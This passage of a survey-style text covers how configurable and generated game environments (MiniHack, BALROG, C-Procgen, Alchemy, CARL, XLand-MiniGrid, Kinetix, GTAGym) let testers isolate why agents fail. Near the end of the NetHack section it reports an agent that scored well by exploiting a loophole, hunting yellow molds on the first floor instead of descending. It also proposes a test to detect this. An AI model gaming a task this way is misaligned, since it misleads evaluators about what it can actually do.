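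Several of these weaknesses arise from the effort needed to make levels, and AI coding agents have begun to reduce that effort. Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026) used them in *DUOCOOK* to build 3D kitchens in which one model controls two cooks. One Claude Opus 5 process wrote the building instructions from a reference image, and another carried them out in a game editor. The researchers then fixed the results by hand. In one scene they moved rocks out of a truck bed and removed a wall that hid the kitchen from the camera.

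The researchers have records for 27 levels, some of which did not make the final set of 20. These levels took 108 agent runs and 25.3 hours of agent time, and cost $352.70 in model fees. The median level took 3 runs and 1.2 hours of a person's attention, and cost $11.65. These figures include discarded attempts. The researchers had to submit the instructions more than once for 25 of the 27 levels.

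These costs cover construction but not design, because the kitchens follow layouts from the existing video game Overcooked. The ARC-AGI-3 studio found that thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. The foundation also paid human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, and recorded 2,893 attempts while producing 135 finished games. That is roughly $300 in tester fees for each finished game, about 25 times the median model fee for a DuoCook kitchen.

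At DuoCook's median figures, 1,000 levels would cost nearly $12,000 and take about 1,200 hours of an operator's time, so a generator remains the only practical source of levels for measuring an average precisely or training an agent on thousands of them. Coding agents make more difference to small, controlled tests. With about $1,200 and 120 hours, a designer could produce 50 pairs of kitchens, each pair identical except for a second chopping board in one kitchen. These pairs would isolate the effect of sharing equipment better than DuoCook's existing categories do, because kitchens in different categories also differ in layout.

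Coding agents let designers build levels more easily, so they can replace exposed levels more often. They also have more reason to do so, because developers can use the same agents to build imitation levels for training.

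## How does MiniHack restore control over NetHack levels?

A tester can also describe the parts of a level that matter and let a program fill in the rest. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool for doing this in NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels are far richer than those of most research environments.

### The full game

NetHack dates from 1987. The player goes down through more than 50 floors to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, climbs back out and then must get through five difficult final floors. A program generates a new dungeon for every game. Death is permanent, and people often need years to win for the first time. The game has more than 580 kinds of monster and about 450 items, many with several uses. A towel, for example, can wipe slippery fingers, serve as a blindfold against monsters with a harmful gaze, or become a weapon when wet.

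In 2020, Heinrich Küttler and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Environment, which lets a program play the full game. It is a demanding test, but an agent's failures are hard to explain. An agent that dies on the fourth floor may have explored badly, fought badly or eaten the wrong thing, and a new seed changes the rooms, monsters and items together. Samvelyan and colleagues built MiniHack because the full game makes it hard to study one question in isolation.

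NetHack's developers had much finer control through a language they had created for describing floors, and every floor in the game has a description file. MiniHack lets researchers write such files, either directly or through a Python interface. NetHack's level compiler then turns the file into a floor, which serves as a complete level for the agent. Researchers can also choose the reward. By default the agent gets 1 for reaching the stairs down, but researchers can instead reward it for eating an apple at the centre of a labyrinth.

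### A level file, line by line

One of the examples from Samvelyan and colleagues describes a small field with two rivers. These are its instructions, apart from the bracket that closes the loop:

| Line | Effect | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|
| `$river=TERRAIN:{'L','W','I'}` | Lists lava, water and ice | The designer |
| `SHUFFLE:$river` | Puts the list in random order | Chance, with each terrain equally likely to come first |
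| `LOOP [2] {` | Runs the next two lines twice | The designer |
| `TERRAIN:randline (0,0),(10,10),5,$river[0]` | Draws a river of the first terrain in the list | The designer sets the two ends, and the game picks the winding path |
| `MONSTER:random,random` | Adds a monster | The game picks both its kind and its position |
| `REPLACE_TERRAIN:(0,0,10,10),'.','T',5%` | Turns some floor squares into trees | The designer sets the 5% share, and the game picks the squares |
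| `STAIR:random,down` | Adds the stairs that the agent must reach | The game picks the position |

Every level from this file has two rivers, two monsters and one staircase. The file shuffles the list before the loop starts, so both rivers always have the same terrain, and about a third of the levels have lava. The designer can set more complicated odds with dice. For example, `2d6` rolls two six-sided dice, so a file that adds a monster when the total is below 7 adds one in about 42% of levels.

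If an agent does badly on these levels and the tester suspects the monsters, the tester can delete the `MONSTER` line to generate a second set of levels with the same mix of rivers, trees and stairs. The difference in average score between the two sets measures the effect of the monsters. The tester needs many levels from each file because the same seed produces different layouts in the two. Without the `MONSTER` line, the game makes fewer random draws, which changes where it puts the trees and stairs. A tester who needs identical layouts can draw the map in the file and give exact coordinates for everything on it.

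Changing the terrain takes more care. If rivers are always lava in one version and always ice in the other, the agent can walk across the ice but dies if it steps into the lava. When the stairs are on the far side of a lava river, the level may be impossible, so even a perfect player's score could fall. HideNSeek, a MiniHack task in which the agent has to avoid a powerful monster, shows one way to prevent this. Its file turns about a third of the field into clouds and a quarter of the remaining floor into trees. It then clears two winding paths between opposite corners, so the agent can always get from any corner to any other.

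### What single changes revealed in 2021

Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with IMPALA, a learning algorithm whose original network was also used in the CoinRun and Procgen experiments. For the navigation tasks, they also tried two methods that give the agent an extra reward for exploring. The agents started with no knowledge of NetHack. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what small changes to a level can reveal.

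In KeyRoom, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the stairs. With the key, door and stairs in random positions, all the methods solved the task in a 5×5 room, but none solved it in a 15×15 room.

The experiment does not establish the paper's claim that this was a failure to "handle generalisation at scale". The agents trained on the same distribution of 15×15 rooms they were tested on, and the paper itself lists KeyRoom as a test of exploration. A simpler explanation is that an agent gets no positive reward until it completes the whole sequence, which rarely happens by accident in a room with nine times the area. To check, a tester could keep the large room and put the key next to the agent. If the agent then learned the task, finding the key was probably the obstacle.

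MultiRoom, a task that Samvelyan and colleagues copied from MiniGrid, sends the agent through a series of rooms to the stairs. They added monsters, locked doors and lava in place of walls, first separately and then all together:

| Version | Two rooms | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Agents learned | Some progress |
| Monsters | Harder to learn than the plain version | Some progress |
| Locked doors | Harder to learn than the plain version | No positive reward |
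| Lava walls | Harder to learn than the plain version | No positive reward |
| All three | No progress | No positive reward |

The separate tests show that in four rooms, locked doors or lava alone were enough to prevent learning, while monsters were not. The two-room results are less conclusive. Agents coped with each addition alone and failed with all three, but the experiment didn't test any pairs, so two additions might have been enough to stop them.

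### What the designer still cannot control

A level file sets the starting position, and NetHack's rules, some of which involve chance, determine what happens next. An attack may hit or miss, and a door may not open at the first attempt. Two agents that start in an identical level and act differently will soon get different random outcomes. Testers therefore need to run each agent several times on each level, even if the file fixes every detail of the starting position.

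When the river file uses `random`, the tester also can't tell from it which monsters can appear or how often. The file contains no record of the game's choice, so two levels may differ greatly in danger without the tester knowing why. MiniHack can show the names of things on the map, which identifies any monster in view. A better solution is to replace `random` with a list of named monsters and a dice roll. Samvelyan and colleagues give an example with four monsters, including a minotaur and a vampire lord, and a four-sided die, so that each appears in a quarter of the levels.

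Some important settings, including the character, are outside the file. MiniHack's default character is a rogue in navigation tasks, a caveman in tasks that involve using objects, and a knight in one set of combat tasks, so a difference in scores between these groups could be partly due to the character. Samvelyan and colleagues advise researchers to keep the character, available actions, observations, episode length and reward the same when comparing methods. Designers are also limited to what NetHack contains. For example, its keys and doors have no colours, so MiniHack cannot exactly reproduce a MiniGrid task that depends on matching their colours.

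Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), describes MiniHack as a way to build tasks "with a focus on generalisation". However, the baseline agents in the 2021 paper were trained and tested on the full distribution of levels for each task, which is the weakest of the three ways to use a list of seeds. The paper advises others to train on a limited number of seeds and test on held-out seeds or the full distribution.

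Following that advice would expose memorised levels, but it would not expose a shortcut that works on every seed, as with CoinRun's coin. The rivers in the example always run between the same two corners, so an agent that used them to find its way would do equally well on new seeds. To detect this, the tester has to change the file, perhaps by moving the ends of the rivers. Including ice only in the test would show how the agent copes with an unfamiliar terrain. Either test means editing a line or two of the MiniHack file.

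### Language models and the BALROG benchmark

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on six games, including MiniHack and the full game of NetHack. At each step the model reads a description of its surroundings, a map made of text characters and a short history, and replies with an action. A MiniHack episode scores 100 if the model completes the task and 0 otherwise.

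The best model on the text version of MiniHack in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 15%. The published standard error implies about 40 episodes, so roughly six succeeded. No model completed a Boxoban puzzle, which requires pushing boulders onto targets, or a Quest, which combines several skills. BALROG's overall MiniHack score averages these with mazes and fights, which gives up much of the control that MiniHack offers. Scores for individual tasks are also imprecise. According to Epoch AI's scoring guide, *BALROG*, tasks get 5 to 25 runs each. MiniHack tasks had five in the original experiments, so one lucky episode could raise a task's score by 20 percentage points.

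NetHack needs a different measure, because almost no agent would ever score above 0 if only winning counted. Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given point went on to win:

Progress = max(P(win | deepest floor reached), P(win | highest experience level reached))

The experience level measures the character's strength and rises as the character defeats monsters. A score of 20% means the agent reached a floor or an experience level from which about one in five people went on to win. It does not mean that the agent finished a fifth of the game or has a 20% chance of winning. An agent that hurries downstairs with poor equipment gets the same credit for depth as a well-prepared human, although it is more likely to die soon afterwards.

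The highest average in 2024 was 1.57%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. Scores have since risen a great deal. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that the best single episode on BALROG's leaderboard scored 20.61%, by GPT-6 Astra. Their own harness logs everything the agent has seen and done, and the agent can search the log with code. With this harness, GPT-5.6 reached 25.66% in its best first episode. That was the best of ten attempts, while Astra's was the best of five, so the comparison somewhat favours the new harness.

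Fox and colleagues also let each agent play five episodes in a row while keeping its log. On average, the best of GPT-5.6's five scores was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and the highest score in any episode was 40.8%. However, all five episodes used the same seed, so the log could have helped with that particular dungeon as well as with NetHack in general. The improvement therefore does not by itself show better play on unseen levels. Changing the seed for the fifth episode would help separate these two effects.

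### Do the small tasks explain failures in the full game?

The most direct evidence comes from Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, who ran the same kind of comparison in both environments. GPT-5, by then an old model, either chose single actions, such as one step north, or chose from a library of "skills". These are short programs, written in advance, that carry out a series of actions such as exploring a floor or fighting a nearby monster. Each percentage in the table comes from 32 episodes:

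| Test | Single actions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| MiniHack: find a wand and use it in combat | 28% | 97% |
| MiniHack: Quest-Hard | 0% | 25% |
| NetHack: reach the fourth floor | 3% | 84% |
| NetHack: reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 3% | 47% |

Even the 28% is a sign of progress since 2021, when no agent learned an easier version of the wand task in which the monster is asleep. The comparison is loose, though, because GPT-5's training data presumably included text about NetHack, while the 2021 agents weren't trained on any such text.

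Skills also brought GPT-5 close to perfect scores on three MiniHack tasks that require only exploring and finding a way through corridors. The parallel gains suggest that GPT-5 rarely got past the first floors of NetHack in large part because it had trouble moving around step by step. They do not show that the model itself had become good at exploring, because the `explore` program does much of the exploring.

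Results on the small tasks explain much less about play beyond the first floors. Across 14 models, skills raised average progress in NetHack from 0.69% to only 1.98%. Cupiał and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to problems like rare situations, managing supplies and long-term planning, which their seven short MiniHack tasks barely test. In one game, GPT-5 ended up in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for dropping gold, but GPT-5 could also use single actions in this run, and it escaped after several failed attempts with other skills.

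Even within MiniHack, failure on Quest-Hard is difficult to explain. The task combines a maze, a river of lava and a monster that the agent must kill with a wand. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at corridors and at using the wand, yet it finished only a quarter of these quests. Either it struggled with the lava and the maze, or it could not combine the parts of the task. MiniHack's separate lava-crossing and maze tasks could help to settle this, but they were not among the seven tasks tested.

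Small failure rates also matter much more in a long game. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that an agent has a 97% chance of surviving each floor, independently of the others. Its chance of surviving 50 floors is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

At 99.5% per floor, the chance would be 78%. A 32-episode test has a standard error of about 3 points at a 97% success rate, so it could not reliably tell these two agents apart. An agent can therefore appear to have mastered every small task and still usually die in the full game.

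The full game is still useful for identifying which small tasks to build. Paglieri and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. A MiniHack level with a hungry character and only rotten food nearby would show how often a model makes this mistake without the other demands of the full game.

Success in the full game can need the same kind of check. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent, trained by Klissarov and colleagues, that reached a 40% success rate on a NetHack task that earlier agents had rarely completed. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it stayed on the first floor instead of going down into the dungeon, and hunted for one kind of monster, the yellow mold, which let it exploit a loophole in the task. A tester could check for this by building two sets of MiniHack levels,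 one with yellow molds and one without, and seeing whether the agent still succeeded without them.

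## How have other designers exposed their generators' parameters?

MiniHack could use a level-description language that NetHack's developers had already written, but Procgen had no such language. In Leaper, for example, Procgen's generator picked the number of traffic lanes for each level. Researchers could not choose that number or find it out afterwards without going into the source code.

### Opening up Procgen

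In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) reworked the code of all 16 Procgen games so that users can set more than 200 parameters directly. Some concern the rules, such as how long an episode lasts and how much of the level the agent can see. Others control the rewards, the agent's speed and jumping ability, the size of the map, or a detail of one game, such as the initial size of the fish in BigFish.

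The original Procgen offered only an easy and a hard mode, and Tan and colleagues show that an easy level can be harder than a hard one. Each mode sets the range of levels the generator can produce, and the ranges can overlap. As an invented example, suppose easy levels have one to four lanes of traffic and hard levels have one to eight, with every number equally likely. If one level is picked at random from each mode, the easy level will have more lanes about 19% of the time.

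C-Procgen can also report the values the generator chose for a random level, so a tester can run ordinary random levels and sort the results by number of lanes afterwards. This kind of sorting was impossible with the one-way doors because nobody knew which levels had them.

The extra control slows the game only slightly. Each step takes 10.6% longer than in the original. Reading a level's settings takes about a fifth as long as an original step, and changing them about two-thirds as long, but a tester normally does each only once per episode. Together they add less than 0.2% to the running time of a 500-step episode.

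Tan and colleagues measured speed but did not train or test any agents. They suggest many uses for the settings, such as building rare situations or raising the difficulty as an agent improves, without showing results for any of them.

### Alchemy and its ideal player

Some designers made the structure of their levels explicit from the start. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed *Alchemy* to be both "accessible", meaning that researchers know exactly how the generator works, and "interesting", meaning that players have to experiment, reason about causes and plan. They thought earlier environments generally had one quality at the expense of the other. Simple gambling tasks are easy to analyse but have little structure, while Procgen and NetHack are complex but hard to analyse.

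In Alchemy, the agent stands at a table with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's appearance and its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent earns the points by dropping the stone in the cauldron. An episode consists of ten one-minute trials. The chemistry, which is what the potions do and what the stones are worth, stays the same for all ten trials and changes in the next episode. The 167,424 possible chemistries share some rules. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects. An agent that has learned these rules can work out much of a new chemistry from a few attempts.

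Because the researchers knew how the generator chooses a chemistry, they could program an "ideal observer". It keeps track of every chemistry that fits what has happened so far, and searches for the actions with the highest expected score by the end of the trial. They also programmed an "oracle", which knows the chemistry in advance, and a crude player that dips a stone in random potions until it reaches the top value. The table compares these with two learning agents, IMPALA and V-MPO:

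| Player | Average score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version of the game | 155.4 |
| Random dipping | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

V-MPO's score of 156.2 would be hard to interpret without these baselines. It is clearly poor, only 8% of the way from random dipping's score to the ideal observer's.

The researchers then looked for the cause by removing one possible obstacle at a time. The symbolic version gives the agent a list of stones and potions, so it does not have to recognise objects or move around a room. V-MPO did no better there, so vision and movement were not the main problem. When the researchers also gave it the chemistry, it performed nearly as well as the ideal observer. The main problem was therefore working out the chemistry, even though the agent's own actions had usually revealed it.

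In the 3D version, telling the agent the chemistry helped less unless it also received the symbolic list, which suggests the agent also struggled to connect the information to what it saw. Training it to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present helped a lot. After this training, the agent approached the ideal observer's score in the symbolic version with no extra information during the test. These agents are now old, and only V-MPO was analysed in this detail, but the same procedure would work for a current model.

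Researchers can also simplify Alchemy by fixing parts of the chemistry, or change the chemistry without warning. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) made an unannounced change in a text version played by language models, and measured their average score over the next ten trials. In the version of Alchemy used in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), calculating an ideal player exactly was practical only when potions had predictable effects. When random noise was added, the researchers had to use a trained network instead.

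### Setting the physics in CARL

*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) adds settings to existing tasks, including pole balancing, simulated walking robots, Super Mario levels and RNA design. Of the 131 settings, 98% affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions and 5% affect the reward. Most are continuous quantities such as gravity, mass or friction. The user chooses a value or a distribution for each, and decides whether the agent can observe it.

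In one experiment, an agent learned to land a spacecraft under varying gravity. The training values came from a normal distribution centred on the gravity of Mars, 3.7 m/s², with a standard deviation of 1.45. The middle 95% of this distribution included Mars and the Moon but not Pluto, Earth, Neptune or Jupiter. Apart from gravity, the game kept its usual random variation. During testing, the researchers also raised the penalty for a crash from 100 to 10,000 points so that a crash could not be mistaken for a clumsy landing.

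Among the planets outside the training range, the agents crashed least on Pluto, where weak gravity gives them more time to land. They earned high rewards there less often than on Mars or the Moon, probably because they burned fuel preparing for a harder landing. They crashed more often on planets with strong gravity, though some landings on Earth and Neptune succeeded. A single "extrapolation" score would have combined wasted fuel under weak gravity with crashes under strong gravity. On Mars and the Moon, agents that could observe the gravity crashed less and earned higher rewards than those that could not.

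The researchers also varied one setting at a time in a task where the agent swings up a pendulum. Small variations in gravity, mass or length made little difference to training, but large ones could make the task hard. *Contextualize Me* (2022) reports the same pattern, and finds that agents that ignore the context cannot fully solve even simple tasks once it varies. In Super Mario, however, Benjamins and colleagues found that varying Mario's inertia more widely made training faster, apparently because low inertia makes it easier to move around and explore.

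### Changing the rules in XLand-MiniGrid

CARL's settings mostly change quantities within a familiar task, while *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) lets users change the rules. It rebuilds the rules and goals of XLand, a generated 3D world that the AI company DeepMind had not released, as an open-source grid world that can run millions of steps per second.

In one of their tasks, the agent has to put a red circle next to a green circle, but there is no red circle at the start. One rule turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are next to each other. Another rule makes the task impossible to finish in that trial if the purple square is put next to a yellow circle. The agent has to discover the goal and the rules over repeated trials.

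A user can write these rules and goals by hand, choose the grid size and number of rooms, and decide whether the agent sees the rules. A generator can also build tasks by working backwards from a goal. It picks a rule that produces an object the goal needs, then may pick another that produces an object the first rule needs, and so on. The user sets the maximum length of these chains and the number of traps and useless objects.

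This structure allows tests that seeds alone cannot provide. Nikulin and colleagues removed some types of goal from the training tasks, left the rules unchanged, and tested agents on 4,096 tasks with the missing goals. A large generalisation gap remained, even on the simplest of their four task collections, where no task needs a chain of rules. Kirk and colleagues expect this kind of test, on entirely new values of an unordered factor, to be the hardest.

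More training on the available tasks was not enough for agents to master them either. On the most varied collection, agents still performed well below the optimum after a trillion steps. The researchers recommend comparing agents by their score at the 20th percentile of tasks, because easy tasks dominate the average. If an agent gets full marks on 75% of tasks and nothing on the rest, its average is 75% but its 20th-percentile score is zero.

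### Training on generated physics, testing on hand-designed levels

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) combines a generator with hand-designed tests. Its levels are built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters in a two-dimensional physics world, and can include a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones.

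The generator gives each level one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It discards levels that solve themselves when the agent does nothing. It can't easily recognise impossible levels, so the training method filters them out by trying each level repeatedly and favouring those with high "learnability":

learnability = p(1 − p)

Here p is the agent's current success rate. A level that the agent wins half the time scores 0.25, one that it wins 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never wins scores 0.

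The agent is tested on 74 hand-designed levels, in three sizes, that it never trains on. The generator could in principle produce all of them, whereas the hand-designed Boulderdash levels in the 2018 experiments by Justesen and colleagues looked nothing like the generated ones. After 5 billion steps on generated levels, agents solved most of the small test levels and some of the medium ones. They improved slowly and unevenly on the large levels, perhaps because more of the large generated levels are impossible and agents learn nothing from those.

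Training on generated levels also gave agents a better starting point for learning a specific task. In Car-Ramp, a car must first back away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little extra training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this result is exceptional and occurred on only 2 of the 74 levels. On one of the large levels, the general agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch.

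To study movement by itself, the researchers kept the body the same and changed only the horizontal position of an unreachable target above it. The trained agent steered a car and a thruster-driven body towards the target very well, and a snake slightly less well. Randomly assembled bodies still tended to move towards the target, but less consistently.

Kinetix's main adjustable property is the number of parts of each kind, which is only a rough measure of difficulty. *DeepPHY* (2025), which tests models that process images and text, uses Kinetix's size classes directly. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) used the generator to vary the number of training levels from 1 to 65,536. The seed for each training run also determined its levels, so differences between runs could have come from the training or the levels, and three runs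 per condition were too few to separate the two effects.

### GTAGym's templates and limits

In *GTAGym* (November 2026), Chen, Fang and colleagues applied bounded settings to a much more elaborate world. They split missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into tasks such as driving to a destination, following a car or escaping from the police, and rebuilt them in a 3D city that runs in a web browser. They also made shooting tasks from still images of the game.

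Each kind of task has a template, which fixes the scene, the rules, the test for success and the time limit. The user then restricts whatever may vary. For example, a driving task might have a route of 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. An escape task might have one to three pursuers that start 20 to 40 metres away and move at 2 to 4 metres per second. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the generator works in two steps:

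θ ~ P_T(· | C)

E = G(T, θ; ξ)

T is the template, C is the set of limits the user chooses, and θ holds the values drawn within those limits. G then builds the environment E from T, θ and a seed ξ. To hold a factor constant, the user sets its lower and upper limits to the same value.

Some combinations are impossible. The city may have no 200-metre route with five turns between the chosen start and destination, and a boat cannot reach an inland address. The generator rejects such combinations and reports a failure if it cannot find a valid one. Otherwise, it saves the final values, the route, the positions of other characters, the seed, and the versions of the template and environment. This lets another researcher rebuild the exact level instead of drawing a similar one from the same ranges.

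The researchers used 150 fixed tasks for testing. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, scored 70.9%, compared with 89.8% for three experienced players. Astra matched the players on on-foot and indoor tasks, but succeeded in only 25.0% of escapes, compared with 81.3% for the players.

Training a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 50 walking tasks from the generator raised its success on the test's 16 walking tasks from 54.2% to 72.9%. The training routes matched the test routes in length and turns but were in different places, so the model had learned something that carried over to new routes of a familiar kind. Its average success in the other categories rose only from 31.8% to 34.8%. Driving stayed at 3.3%, and shooting fell from 73.6% to 68.1%.

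On 100 tasks in the original video game, the trained model succeeded 23 times, compared with 15 before training. This is encouraging, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The game normally pauses while a model decides what to do. When Chen and colleagues removed the pause, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the 3D tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. It still completed every walking and indoor task, but it failed every task that involved following, intercepting or escaping from someone. Changing the level settings instead would allow equally precise experiments, such as adding pursuers one at a time to find out when a model starts getting caught.

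### The case for environments written as code

All the environments so far in this section are programs with explicit rules. Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue that this is a major advantage in their May 2026 position paper, *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They say agents need practice in worlds with different rules, as well as more tasks in the same world. Code is well suited to making such worlds because a researcher can recreate a world exactly, change one rule and leave the rest alone. The researcher can also write automatic checks, for instance that a locked door never opens without a key or that the agent gets the reward only when it reaches the goal.

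The paper proposes a way to decide whether two environments, E and E′, really differ from an agent's point of view:

d(E, E′) = sup_π D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

Here z is the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures how much the probabilities of these records differ between the environments. The result is the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) that any policy π in a chosen set can produce. If it is zero, an agent following any of those policies could not tell the environments apart, however different their code looks. A generator with 200 settings may therefore offer less variety than it appears to, because some settings may have no effect an agent could notice.

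Zhang, Kong and colleagues suggest fixing the rules in code and letting a language model supply content such as web pages, characters or stories. This responds to a common objection that coded worlds are too bare to test broad abilities. They also accept that careful human design is often the fastest way to get a good test, and that an agent that will only work under one set of rules may not need practice with others. Their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show that training on more sets of rules produces better agents.

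### Worlds generated from a prompt

Learned simulators are the main alternative to simulators that calculate the next state from written rules. They use a neural network to predict what the agent would see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, turns a text prompt into a 3D world that a person or agent can explore. Producing a flooded street or a crowded kitchen this way is far easier than having a programmer build it.

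A simulator controlled by prompts is much less useful for finding out why an agent fails. A tester could ask for the same platform game with the coin in a different place, but the new world might also have different ledges, monsters or artwork. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) rejected systems like Genie because, they said, prompts do not give enough control to change a scene precisely. In a comparison of five systems, Zhang, Kong and colleagues list Genie 3 as able to run but not consistent, and as providing no reward. They list the other four, all written as code, as able to run and consistent.

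| What the tester needs | Environment written as code | Learned simulator such as Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a level | Exact values for every exposed setting | A description in words, which leaves many details open |
| Repeat a level | The same settings, seed and software version recreate it | No guarantee that the world behaves the same way again |
| Verify the result | The program can check its own state, such as whether the agent has the key | No built-in score, so a person or another model has to judge |

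These limits may not last, since Genie 3 is more than a year old and learned simulators are improving. But researchers still use programmed environments to check the learned ones. *KineBench* (July 2026) tests learned simulators of robot manipulation on 20 tasks in ManiSkill3, a conventional physics simulator. One group of tasks matches the training data, another contains related but unfamiliar tasks, such as opening a box that faces a new way, and a third changes how the scene looks. The researchers can separate these kinds of generalisation because they control the scenes in ManiSkill3.

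Yeo and colleagues used an editable list of the objects in a simulated home, with their positions and rotations, instead of prompts. A language model uses the path a robot took through the home to decide which furniture to move to make the next attempt harder. If a move would send a chair through a bed, the program slides the chair towards the requested position and stops it just before the collision. A tester would therefore need to record the chair's final position, which may differ from the requested one. This is an early demonstration, and the researchers had not yet trained a robot on the altered homes.

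### The price of more settings

C-Procgen has about 12 settings per game on average. Testing every combination of just two values per setting would take 2¹² = 4,096 versions of a game. A standard error of 3 percentage points requires 278 levels per version, as noted earlier, so the tester would have to run more than 1.1 million levels. That may be feasible for a small network playing a fast game, but not for a large language model that takes dozens of turns per level. Tan and colleagues also warn of "parameter overload".

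The usual shortcut is to change one setting at a time, which would need only 13 versions, including the default. But this can miss settings that interact. Suppose that an agent in the game Ninja wins 90% of levels by default, 85% when it can see less of the level and 80% when it has less control in mid-air. If the two effects simply added up, it would win 75% with both changes. Now suppose that it actually wins 40%, because it can no longer correct a jump after seeing the landing place too late. The interaction is the effect of reduced vision with poor control minus its effect with normal control:

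(40 − 80) − (85 − 90) = −35 points

Testing each change separately would have suggested that both were minor. To find the problem, the tester needs all four versions (neither change, each change alone, and both) and has to guess which pairs of settings are worth testing together. Benjamins and colleagues varied only one setting at a time, so their results do not show how the settings interact.

Rejecting impossible levels can cause a related problem. If a city has few short routes with many turns, a generator like GTAGym's will tend to produce longer routes when the number of turns is higher. An agent may then seem to struggle with turns when it actually struggles with distance. The tester can check for this in the saved configurations, and could largely prevent it by narrowing the range of route lengths.

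Letting researchers choose their own settings also makes papers harder to compare. Benjamins and colleagues found that researchers testing generalisation on the pole-balancing task had used different pole lengths, or different distributions of lengths, so their scores did not measure the same thing. C-Procgen makes this more likely because it has no standard test, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

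Other designers have fixed some choices for everyone. CARL comes with recommended ranges and distributions. XLand-MiniGrid offers ready-made collections of one million or three million sets of rules, which users can split into training and test tasks. Kinetix has 74 hand-designed levels, and GTAGym has 150 tasks. Researchers can compare agents on a fixed set like these and use adjustable levels to investigate the agents' failures, as long as they publish the exact settings for both.

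## Can precision be recovered after levels are generated?

Some generators have no useful settings, and rewriting one, as Tan and colleagues did for Procgen, takes a lot of work. A tester can still label the generated levels and look for features associated with failure, search for levels where the agent fails, or change how often the agent trains on each level. These approaches require different information about the generator and help answer different questions.

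### Inferring abilities from labelled levels

Labels alone would probably have revealed the problem with the one-way doors. But real levels usually differ in many ways at once, and a single level may require several abilities. Suppose an agent fails to fetch food that has rolled behind a wall at the top of a ramp. It may have lost track of the hidden food, forgotten which wall to look behind or failed to climb the ramp. If it does well on other levels with ramps and other levels that test memory, it probably lost track of the food.

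Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. The tester labels each level with the features that should affect success, such as the distance to the food. The tester also lists the abilities that those features call for, any biases the agent may have, and a noise term for unexplained results. A "measurement layout" connects these to the agent's chance of success through a set of formulas. For a simple food-finding task, the formulas are roughly

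P(reaches the food) = σ(navigation ability − navigation demand + left-right effect)

P(sees the food) = σ(visual ability − visual demand)

P(success) = P(reaches the food) × P(sees the food)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and the full model also includes the noise. If an agent's navigation score is 2 points above what the level demands, it has an 88% chance of getting to the food. If its eyesight just meets the demand, it has a 50% chance of seeing the food, so its overall chance of success is 44%. The formulas multiply the two probabilities because good navigation doesn't help an agent that can't see the food. If one ability could make up for another, the tester would add the abilities instead.

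The tester runs the agent on the labelled levels, then uses Bayesian inference to estimate the abilities that would best explain its successes and failures, with a range of uncertainty for each. The tester can then use the same formulas to predict how the agent will do on a new level.

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 68 entrants in a competition based on Animal-AI, using 69 of its simpler tasks. They labelled each task with the food's size and distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. One entrant, Juohmaru, succeeded in 54% of the tasks and did worse when the food was smaller, further away or behind it. The model's estimate of Juohmaru's navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so there was a lot of uncertainty even though the agent's behaviour was fairly regular. Two other entrants had strong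 biases, one to the left and one to the right.

To check the predictions, the researchers held back a fifth of the tasks, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated this 15 times. For entrants that succeeded in 20 to 70% of tasks, the model predicted results better than the entrant's average success rate did. Entrants that nearly always passed or failed had little variation in their results for the model to explain.

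### When features vary together

The true abilities of the competition entrants were unknown, so Burden and colleagues also tested the method on 30 imaginary agents. One team invented the agents' abilities and simulated their results on tests for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. A second team inferred the abilities from the results alone. Its descriptions were correct about 75% of the time, and it was especially good at finding the one weakness of an otherwise capable agent.

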